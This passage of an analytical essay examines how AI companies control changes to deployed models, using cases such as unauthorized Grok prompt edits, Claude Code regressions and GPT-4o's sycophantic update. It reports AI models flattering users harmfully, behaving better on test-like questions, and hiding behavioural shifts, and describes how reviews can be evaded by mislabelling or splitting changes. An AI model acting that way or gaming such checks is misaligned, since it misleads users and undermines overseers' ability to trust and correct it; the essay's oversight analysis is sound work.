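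The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a different version, in which reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. Both accounts may be true, since an employee who consulted nobody could have put the line into a large update and its reviewers could have overlooked it. Even people who knew the company disagreed in public about whether it required review. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer who asked whether staff could really change the prompt without review, and another user who replied that of course they could not and that Babuschkin was doing damage control.

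Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", because users could see the prompt and had found the problem. However, The Decoder points out that the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to stop Grok from accidentally including it in replies. Users saw the line only after it had taken effect.

On 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok's answers on the same subject had shifted again. Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Trump and Musk when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. The models gave the new answer even when the question was reworded or followed up, which The Decoder took as a sign of deliberate modification. Its test cannot show which component xAI changed, if any, or who approved the change. A company could produce such a shift by changing the weights, the search step or the prompt, so a list that covered only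 one of these would miss changes to the other two.

The next unauthorized edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the names of HBO's streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. xAI traced it to the edit, which had changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X so that it directed the model to give a specific response on a political topic.

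This time xAI acknowledged that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that the company did not identify the person responsible. xAI announced that it would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

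xAI kept the promise to publish, though not completely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, found in November 2025 that xAI was regularly releasing the prompts for several Grok products. In July, however, Willison had looked for a line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month, and it was missing from the history of published prompts. He judged the company's manual process inadequate and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. A public copy of the main prompt file would not reveal text that other code adds, as xAI says happened in July.

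The other two promises are harder to check. A published prompt shows what changed but not who approved it, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's new checks work. The July instructions stayed in use for 16 hours, so if the monitoring team was working by then, it did not end the episode quickly.

### A badly drawn line and an unenforced one

After a harmful change, a company should check whether its written rule required approval. If it did not, the rule covered too little, and the company needs to add the component to the list or narrow an exemption. If the rule required approval and the log shows none, the rule was adequate but the company did not enforce it. If a second person did approve the change, that reviewer lacked the time, information or independence to stop it.

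The May edit to Grok belongs in the middle group. xAI already required review of prompt changes, so a longer list of covered surfaces would not have helped. A technical block might have, especially if no single employee could change the live prompt. Engadget's report does not explain how the editor bypassed the process, so we can't tell which gap xAI had to close. The February edit is either another case of weak enforcement or a failed review, depending on whose account is right. If xAI had no rule on prompts at that time, it is also a case of a badly drawn line.

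Adding components to the list takes reviewers' time on every future edit to them, and it adds little protection if staff can still bypass the block on unapproved changes. To test enforcement, the company can ask an employee to try to put a harmless, unapproved line into a copy of the live system. It can also have software repeatedly compare what the servers are running with the latest approved versions. NIST's catalogue includes such measures, with organisations reviewing their systems for unauthorized changes and responding by alerting staff, restoring the approved settings or, in extreme cases, halting the affected processing.

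Executives may be able to get around a block that stops engineers. A chief executive could order an administrator to switch it off, and the company might not consider this a breach of its rules. The rule should therefore state who can suspend the block, require two people to do it, and require that a record be sent to someone neither of them manages.

### The five sample changes under three rules

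Three invented rules show how much depends on the drafting.

- **Short list.** Changes to weights, system prompts and filters need approval.
- **Exemption list.** Every change needs approval except those to temperature, retrieved documents and the text of buttons and menus.
- **Long list with a range.** Changes to weights, system prompts, filters, routing, tools, logit biases and default reasoning effort need approval, as does any temperature outside 0.6 to 0.9.

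| Sample change | Short list | Exemption list | Long list with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | One person | One person | Second person |
| B: bias of −5 on a politician's name | One person | Second person | Second person |
| C: prompt line that caps reply length | Second person | Second person | Second person |
| D: default reasoning effort lowered | One person | Second person | Second person |
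| E: newly fine-tuned weights | Second person | Second person | Second person |

Under the short list, three of the five changes, including B, would not need approval, even though the list names the components that people worry about most. The exemption list misses A only because it exempts all temperature changes. If it exempted only changes within a set range, A would need approval.

The long list holds all five changes for approval, but a second person's review may not help with every one. B is the easiest to judge, because a reviewer who saw a politician's name next to a negative number would likely ask why it was there. Software usually identifies tokens by number, though, so the review page has to show the name as well as the raw setting. With C, a reviewer would probably have approved the line, because Anthropic's own tests had found nothing wrong. With E, the reviewer has to rely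 on the training data, the training code and test results.

A useful list specifies what evidence the author of a change must supply for each component it covers. For a logit bias, that might be the affected word and the reason for the change. For new weights, it would be a record of the training data and a comparison with the version the company last approved.

### What a list is good at and what it costs

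Software can apply a list before anyone runs a test, because it only has to check which files an edit changes. Engineers therefore know from the start whether they will need a colleague's approval. Auditors can check compliance without understanding language models. They sample changes from the log, confirm that someone other than the author approved each change to a listed component, and compare the approved files with those running on the servers.

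A list also applies regardless of the author's motive. Every logit bias gets a second opinion, so nobody has to accuse the engineer who writes change B of partisanship to ask for one. This matters in an office where people would hesitate to question a friend or a manager.

The expense comes mainly from reviewing trivial edits. In the earlier invented example, review was worth up to $500 per change when one change in a thousand was harmful. If only one spelling correction in 100,000 is harmful, reviewing each one is worth at most $5, or a few minutes of an engineer's time. A company might want to exempt spelling corrections, but if the person making the edit decides whether it qualifies, anyone can use the exemption to avoid review. It would be safer to keep the prompt on the list and make review of small edits fast, for example by requiring approval from one available colleague instead of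 a committee.

Gaps in the list are the more serious weakness, because engineers add features after the company has written it, and each feature can create a new way to affect the model's answers. A company can reduce this risk by configuring its servers to load only components that someone has classified, though this will occasionally cause a launch to fail.

Some influences on a model are outside the company's control. No approval rule at xAI could have blocked the web pages whose jokes Grok 4 repeated in July 2025. A list can cover the choice of search sources and the rules for using them, but not what each page contains. A business that builds on another company's model has a similar problem if the supplier updates the model without notice. It can ask for a fixed version and require approval before switching to a new one.

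### What developers publish about their rules

Most AI developers publish little about the contents of their system prompts, and even less about who must approve them. In its November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of the most advanced models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. The institute counted three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's log does not apply to its API, and the published prompts leave out the descriptions of some tools.

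xAI has said that it reviews prompt changes the same way it reviews code changes. Anthropic lists two-party authorization for access to model weights, and after the Claude Code episode it made promises about tests but not about approvers. Google describes the broadest rule of the three, which by default requires another engineer to review configuration as well as code.

None of these statements fully lists the model changes that need two people, though the companies may have more detailed private rules. For example, it is unclear from Anthropic's and xAI's statements whether one employee could make sample change B (a logit bias stored as ordinary configuration) alone. Google's default would cover that change unless the exception for machine-learning development applied.

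Publishing the list would let customers and researchers point out a missing component before someone exploits it. It could also help an outsider with a stolen account find the gaps. Keeping the list secret offers much less protection against insiders, because employees who work with the system can usually learn which edits need approval by making them.

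## Thresholds set by measured changes in behaviour

A company can sort edits by how they change the model's answers, instead of by whether the edited component is on a list. It tests the model before and after each change, and a second person must approve the change if the results may have worsened by more than a set amount. A spelling correction then usually goes through without this approval, while an edit to a component that is not on the list can still need it. This method takes many test runs and works only for behaviour that the company tests.

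### Running the comparison

The company first freezes a baseline, which is the exact weights, prompts, settings and software that it last approved. It also fixes an evaluation suite, a set of automated tests that can run on any version of the model. For each measure in the suite, it sets a margin, the largest worsening that still counts as immaterial. When someone proposes a change, software runs the suite on the baseline and the changed version and compares the results. The change needs approval if any measure may have worsened by more than its margin.

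*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a small test suite built from a product's core tasks and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or much of the document collection changes. The comparison checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive text and worse bias, and ignores differences in wording.

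The original and changed versions of a model should be tested side by side on the same machines, rather than comparing new scores with an old baseline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Kaplan also compared each model with itself, using two independent samples of answers, and found a false difference in 2 of 40 cases on one set of questions, about what chance predicts. A company's test suite that finds false differences much more often than that isn't ready to be used for setting a threshold.

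Another check is to plant faults on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety rules from the prompt of a ticket-handling system. The share of answers that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the release check blocked the edit. A subtler edit also failed the check, although it lowered that share by only 2 points on one set. With 60 tickets per set, that is about one ticket, which could easily be chance.

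### Evidence that nothing material has changed

If a change is exempt from approval whenever tests find no statistically significant difference, real changes in behaviour can escape review because the tests were too small to detect them. Suppose a change lowers a model's success rate on some task from 70% to 64%. With 100 runs per version, a test at the usual 5% level will miss that fall about 85% of the time. An author could also avoid review deliberately by running fewer tests.

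Drug regulators faced this problem when companies wanted to show that a new treatment was no worse than an old one. They use a non-inferiority test, which treats the new treatment as unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the same rule for comparing predictive models. Let d be the change in a score where higher is better, and M the margin by which the score may worsen. The new version passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for d (the range of true values that fit the data) lies above −M. If the score measures a harmful response, so that higher is worse, the upper end must lie below +M.

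Some invented results show how the two rules differ when the margin is 3 points:

| Runs per version | Task success, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant difference? | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% and 66% | −13.1 to +5.1 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 70% and 69% | −2.8 to +0.8 | No | No |
| 20,000 | 70% and 68.8% | −2.1 to −0.3 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 70% and 64% | −7.8 to −4.2 | Yes | Yes |

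Under this rule, a change usually goes to a reviewer if the test is small. With 100 runs per version, the new version would have to score about 10 points better than the baseline to pass. An author could still repeat the test until it passed by chance. If a change worsens a measure by exactly the margin, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 22%. The company should therefore log every attempt and limit repeats.

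The third row of the table, a real but immaterial difference, also occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four of 12 models. None exceeded 4.8 points, which was within the 10-point margin, so the researchers call them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A 10-point margin may be sensible for judging whether two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, but it would be far too wide for measuring changes in compliance with dangerous requests.

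The company has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because statistics cannot determine it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points of accuracy and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed versions of coding models, uses 3 points, because even the smallest gain from moving up to a much larger model was 5.2 points. Its main conclusions hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but a margin outside that range might have reversed one of them. For harmful responses, it helps to convert the margin into a number of responses. If users make a million requests of a certain kind, a margin of half a point permits up to 5,000 more harmful answers.

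### How many runs a margin takes

When each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number of runs per version needed to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real change of that size. Showing that a measure has stayed within its margin takes a similar number:

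| Aim | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise in a harmful response from 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| Detect a fall in task success from 70% to 67% | about 3,760 |
| Show that a 1% harmful rate has not risen by 0.5 points, if it has not changed | about 6,200 |
| Show that 70% success has not fallen by 3 points, if it has not changed | about 3,660 |
| Show the same if success has really fallen by 1 point | about 8,300 |

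Halving the margin requires roughly four times as many runs. Very rare failures are even harder to measure, because they may not appear in any of the runs. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 runs will all be clean, so zero failures in 300 runs rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs.

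Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that businesses set separate thresholds for each kind of risk before they adopt a supplier's new model. Their example for a coding assistant requires more than 95% of database tasks to pass, all structured output to be correctly formatted, and no security violations. No finite number of runs can show that the true rate of violations is zero, which affects how a company can word such a rule. Their own trial used 25 prompts with three to five runs each, and they say they chose its thresholds by intuition. Even 125 runs without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of 2.4%.

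Running this many trials is expensive when tasks are long. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-percentage-point drop in an AI agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios would then need 5,000 trials, and at $5 to $15 per trial, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 trials may be low, because if both versions have to be measured afresh, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes over 200 trials per version at the 90% power that Bhardwaj assumes.

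A sequential test can save runs by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. It uses stricter limits to allow for the repeated checks. Bhardwaj reports that this cut trials by 78%. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance, which works much like a margin. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. Sequential tests find large changes in few runs, but they still need many runs to establish that a change is harmless when it falls just inside its margin.

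### Asking both versions the same questions

When two versions of a model attempt different tasks, differences in task difficulty add noise to the comparison. A paired test gives both versions the same tasks and counts only those where their results differ. Suppose 10% of tasks change result, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. The success rate has fallen by 3 percentage points, and about 860 tasks are enough to detect the drop, compared with 3,760 per version without pairing. Pairing helps less when more results change. If the two versions' results were unrelated, about 43% of tasks would change result and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

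Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions needed to detect a change. When the two versions' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores by question halves that number. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.) Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness of sampling. Under Miller's assumptions, the formula implies that a suite of 198 questions can detect a change of about 13 points if each version answers each question once, and about 7 points if it answers ten times. Further repeats add little, since the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that would alter the behaviour under test.

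Near-duplicate questions add less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Miller re-examined results on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent made the results look three times as precise as they were. A company that writes 50 paraphrases of each question should count only the original questions towards its sample size.

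*AgentDevel* (2026) bases its release decision on flips, which are tasks whose result changes between versions, especially those that the old version passed and the new one fails. A reviewer can read those cases one by one, which isn't possible with only an average score. But a company can't forbid flips altogether, because even the same version can answer the same question differently. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version changed its answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again.

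### Testing many measures at once

If a company measured 20 behaviours and required approval only when one worsened significantly, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, which can change conclusions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-examined a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. With 20 measures, the simplest correction cuts the chance of detecting a real worsening on one of them from 80% to about 41%, so adding tests would make a harmful change more likely to escape approval.

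The non-inferiority rule avoids this, because the change must pass on every measure. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) explains that a change is no more likely to wrongly pass this combined test than to pass on the one measure it should have failed. But harmless changes fail more often, which leads to unnecessary reviews. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 measures, and the results are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of passing on all of them. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many runs on each measure, which requires more computing time.

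### Rates, distances and the worst-affected group

The simplest measure is the change in a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. It is easy to understand, and it shows whether behaviour has improved or worsened. However, an average can hide a change in only a few behaviours, so each behaviour needs its own margin. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan tested a fine-tuned model on seven kinds of unsafe behaviour, and the overall score did not change even though two of the seven had shifted clearly.

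A distance measures how much the distribution of a model's outputs has changed. Total variation distance, for example, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible outputs. If it is 0.01, no type of answer has become more or less common by more than one percentage point. There are too many possible texts to measure this directly for full answers, so researchers compare simpler features. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of properties such as word count and the share of long words, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Sample change C (the cap on reply length) would trigger that test because it is meant to shorten replies. A distance does not indicate whether a change is good or bad, so a person still has to judge that.

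Measuring the worst result in any user group protects people whose results an average would hide, such as speakers of a less common language. Each group needs a full sample, so detecting the fall from 70% to 67% in each of ten groups takes about 37,600 runs per version. If the original 3,760 runs were split among the groups, each would get only 376, and a harmless change would on average appear to lower success by about 5 points in the worst-looking group, purely by chance.

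### Detecting changes from outside

Customers who use a model through an API have reason to check whether it has changed, and several research groups have built cheap detectors. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these probabilities over repeated requests and test whether the averages have changed. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supply these probabilities.

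*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) removed that requirement. Its method searches for prompts at which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0, the model sometimes answers with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then returns only one of them.

Both teams tested their methods on small open models that they had altered by further training, by deleting weights or by adding noise. They report accuracy as the chance that the method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing:

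| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token (2025) | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions (2025) | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts (2025) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Comparison of replies at temperature 0 (2026) | 0.88 | $67 |
| Nearly tied tokens (2026) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The 2026 tests used more models, so the figures from the two years are not strictly comparable. The method based on ties still scored 0.87 on models that had received a single step of extra training. Over 23 days of live use, it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

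Like Kröger and Barkett's test for edited system prompts, these detectors flag any change, material or not. A company can use them to find changes that never went through its approval system, but they would probably miss sample change B. A bias against a politician's name barely changes the other tokens' probabilities unless the name was a likely next word, which it rarely is after the letter "x".

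### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show how changes can get past a company that does test. Anthropic dates the causes as follows:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
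| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic found in its tests that lower reasoning effort slightly reduced intelligence, and it accepted the loss. It later called this the wrong tradeoff and set the default effort to high for most models and to an even higher level for Opus 4.7. A behavioural threshold would have helped only if its margin had been smaller than the measured loss.

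The fault of 26 March made Claude forget why it had chosen its course of action, but only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The tests did not reproduce that condition. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid the symptoms from staff, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With the surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

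The length limit, on which sample change C is based, came from work on Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. The limit passed weeks of tests before a broader suite showed the 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the damage to the limit in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the limit alone might have understated the damage.

A 3% drop resembles the worked example above, but Anthropic points to the narrow range of its tests, and nothing in its account suggests that too few runs caused the miss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also calls the suite too narrow. The article overstates the failure when it says that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, since they had measured the loss from lower reasoning effort. It also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files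 and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing it first. Records of ordinary use can therefore supply behavioural measures that a prepared suite lacks, but only after a change has reached users.

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model separately for prompt changes, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and told its engineers to confine instructions meant for one model to that model. More of its staff will use the same build as the public. The company did not publish how large a drop in performance would stop a release.

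### Judging answers instead of instructions

Regulators face a similar choice between reading prompts and testing models. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue that a system prompt shows what a developer wants but does not establish what the model will do. An instruction's effect can vary with its phrasing, the length of the conversation and the model. Words such as "truth-seeking" also have no settled meaning, so one regulator might expect the model to cite sources while another expects it to refuse false premises.

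The essay warns that officials who judge only the text of a prompt may certify good intentions rather than the model's behaviour. A company could even write a prompt to please officials while using fine-tuning to make the model behave differently. The essay describes records of prompts, including who approved each version and why, as a useful supplement to tests. Those tests should cover different settings and languages, check for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, and be repeated after every update.

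Inside a company, the argument applies to sample change C, because only a test could reveal its harm. It does not apply to B, because a reviewer would probably question that change on sight, whereas a general test suite might contain no question about that politician. Someone has to think of the test beforehand, and people who can imagine a misuse clearly enough to test for it might also have listed the component involved.

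Whoever owns the test suite can exempt a change from approval by dropping a difficult set of questions, widening a margin or choosing a weaker baseline. The company should therefore also require approval for edits to the suite and its margins, and the approver should come from outside the team whose changes the suite tests.

A developer who knows the test questions can make a changed model pass them without preserving the behaviour they are meant to measure. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) acknowledge in *Silent Updates* that any threshold has this weakness. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders questions that the developer can't see, and expect either measure to reduce the problem but not remove it. New questions need not prevent a comparison, because both versions of the model can answer them. Tests can also miss problems when nobody is trying to game them.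 In 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o on the strength of good metrics and soon had to withdraw it.

A model may also behave better on questions that look like tests. Kaplan checked for this and found that behaviour changed at least as much on the most test-like questions as on the others, but could not rule out the effect. The biases of an AI judge that marks the answers are less of a concern. If they are the same for both versions, they largely cancel in the comparison, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change.

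Abraham and Bucknall's own proposal uses both kinds of threshold, but to trigger disclosure and retesting rather than internal approval. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a smaller drift in behaviour would require an update to the documentation. The numerical thresholds they give are only illustrations. The company would also have to log and disclose any change to a listed component, such as a prompt, filter or routing rule.

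### The five sample changes under a behavioural threshold

Suppose a company's suite measures success on coding and general tasks, with a margin of 3 points, and compliance with harmful requests, with a margin of half a point.

| Sample change | Likely result | A test that would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| A: temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | May pass | Repeated answers to each request, with a margin for how often they disagree |
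| B: bias of −5 on a politician's name | Passes | Open questions to which the name is one possible answer |
| C: prompt line that caps reply length | Depends on the breadth of the coding tests | A broad suite for each model, with the whole prompt in place |
| D: default reasoning effort lowered | Depends on the margin | Hard tasks, and safety tests at every effort setting |
| E: newly fine-tuned weights | Uncertain | Safety tests with reasoning on and off |

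In Larsen's experiment, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, so Change A could pass. A 5-point margin on disagreement between repeated answers would have required approval for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Qwen3 8B.

B is easy to detect with the right question. If the model named the politician in half of its answers before the change and in 0.7% afterwards, ten or twenty runs per version would show the difference. Without that question, extra runs are useless. If the name normally comes up in one conversation in 10,000, the total variation distance between the versions across all conversations is at most 0.0001.

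Under the broader suite, C would have gone to a reviewer. If Anthropic's 3% means percentage points, no interval around that result can fall entirely within a 3-point margin. For D, a true loss of 1 point would usually pass with 8,300 runs per version, regardless of what users thought of it.

The measured effect of E can depend on a setting outside the new weights, such as whether reasoning is on. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. One measure was how often the models declined resources or powers that their task did not need. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning off, the harmful version declined them 30 points less often. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift,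 so lowering the effort from high to medium, as in D, might not expose it. But if a company tested E only with reasoning on, and later let one engineer switch reasoning off to save money, users would see behaviour that the suite had never measured.

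## Changes that are mislabelled or split into small parts

Before a company can apply a threshold, someone has to classify the change. They decide which component an edit touches, whether it corrects an instruction or adds one, which tests it needs, and whether five related edits count as one change or five. A wrong decision can let a harmful change through without approval, even if the list of components is complete and the tests are accurate.

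### Who classifies a change

A company can leave this decision to the author of the change, to a colleague or to software. It can also let the author decide and have auditors check some of the decisions later.

| Who classifies | Likely errors | Likely abuses |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Overlooks the same side effect twice, once when writing the change and again when labelling it | Describes a political edit as a technical fix |
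| A second person | Relies on the author's description | Approves a friend's label as a favour; authors seek out the most lenient colleague |
| An automatic rule | Treats a change as harmless because it touches an unlisted file | The author puts the same instruction somewhere the software does not check |
| The author, with later audit | Harm continues until the audit | Someone makes a change that only has to last a few days, such as the week before an election |

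Having a second person label each change protects best against careless or dishonest labels, but much of the work of approval is getting a colleague to read the change. If that colleague has to understand the change to label it, they might as well approve or reject it. An automatic rule takes almost no effort per change and treats everyone alike, but it can check only facts that software can read, such as file names and test scores.

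Auditing changes afterwards relies on deterrence. Suppose auditors examine 5% of the changes that authors labelled immaterial and recognise half of the mislabelled ones they see. Each mislabelled change then has a 2.5% chance of discovery. If an author splits one into ten parts, and auditors recognise each part as easily as the whole, the chance that they discover at least one part is 22%. But a part usually looks less suspicious than the whole. If auditors are only a tenth as likely to recognise each part, the chance falls back to about 2.5%, and splitting the change doesn't increase the author's risk of discovery.

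The auditors also need to be independent and fast. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board, so that the managers they examine cannot suppress the findings. The paper cites an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit could find a mislabelled change three releases after it was made. More frequent audits catch errors sooner but slow down the development and safety teams.

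These arrangements work better together. Software can assign each change a minimum label, which the author or any colleague may raise but only an independent approver may lower. Auditors can then focus on changes that stayed at the minimum. In some regulated industries, outside supervisors can also overrule a company's classification.

### OpenAI's "subtle" update

An honest company can also misjudge a change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

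OpenAI estimated that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The brief collects users' reports of ChatGPT's replies. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff usually tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for launch. Candidate adjustments for the April update included better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, as well as fresher data.

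Automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discourage it and the company had discussed the risk for some time.

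OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because results elsewhere were good and the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched early use for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have made the service unstable.

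OpenAI's early explanation is that changes which had each looked beneficial made the model more prone to flattery when combined. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 4 points higher. If the company adds only one of them, the honest answer still leads by 6 points, and training still favours honesty. If it adds all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and training begins to favour flattery. The company could have tested each new signal alone and found little wrong.

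The new weights may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If so, OpenAI released changes to both the weights and the system message at once.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to formally approving a model's behaviour before each launch and treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping the launch. It said it would block a launch because of indirect measurements or staff impressions even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025, a Georgetown Law brief noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.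 The brief also listed as open questions how OpenAI had approved the April update and who had authorised it.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it skipped any tests because it expected a subtle change. The label did affect what users learned, and people who do not know that a model has changed have less reason to distrust sudden praise. OpenAI did test the combined model, but that was not enough without a test for flattery or more weight on the testers' doubts.

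### One tester's doubt

A company could treat a change as material whenever any tester objects to it. Suppose ten testers each object to 40% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones, and reach their views independently. If one objection were enough, over 99% of harmful changes would go to an approver, but so would 65% of harmless ones. Requiring two objections would lower those figures to 95% and 26%. Real testers talk to each other and miss some of the same problems, so their objections would overlap more and a second one would add less information.

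One argument for the stricter rule is that an objection only brings in another reader and does not stop the change. That is a small burden for a small prompt edit that would otherwise need no approval, such as sample change C. Testers can also notice problems nobody has thought to measure, as they did with GPT-4o.

However, a tester's vague feeling that something is wrong is hard to check or argue with. People often dislike a new tone because they were used to the old one, and a tester could object to delay a rival team. Approvers would also learn to ignore objections if they usually led to nothing. The company can reduce these problems by asking the tester to save the answers that seemed wrong. Someone else then puts the same questions to the old and new versions, and other testers compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. If they see the same fault, the company can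 start to build a test for it.

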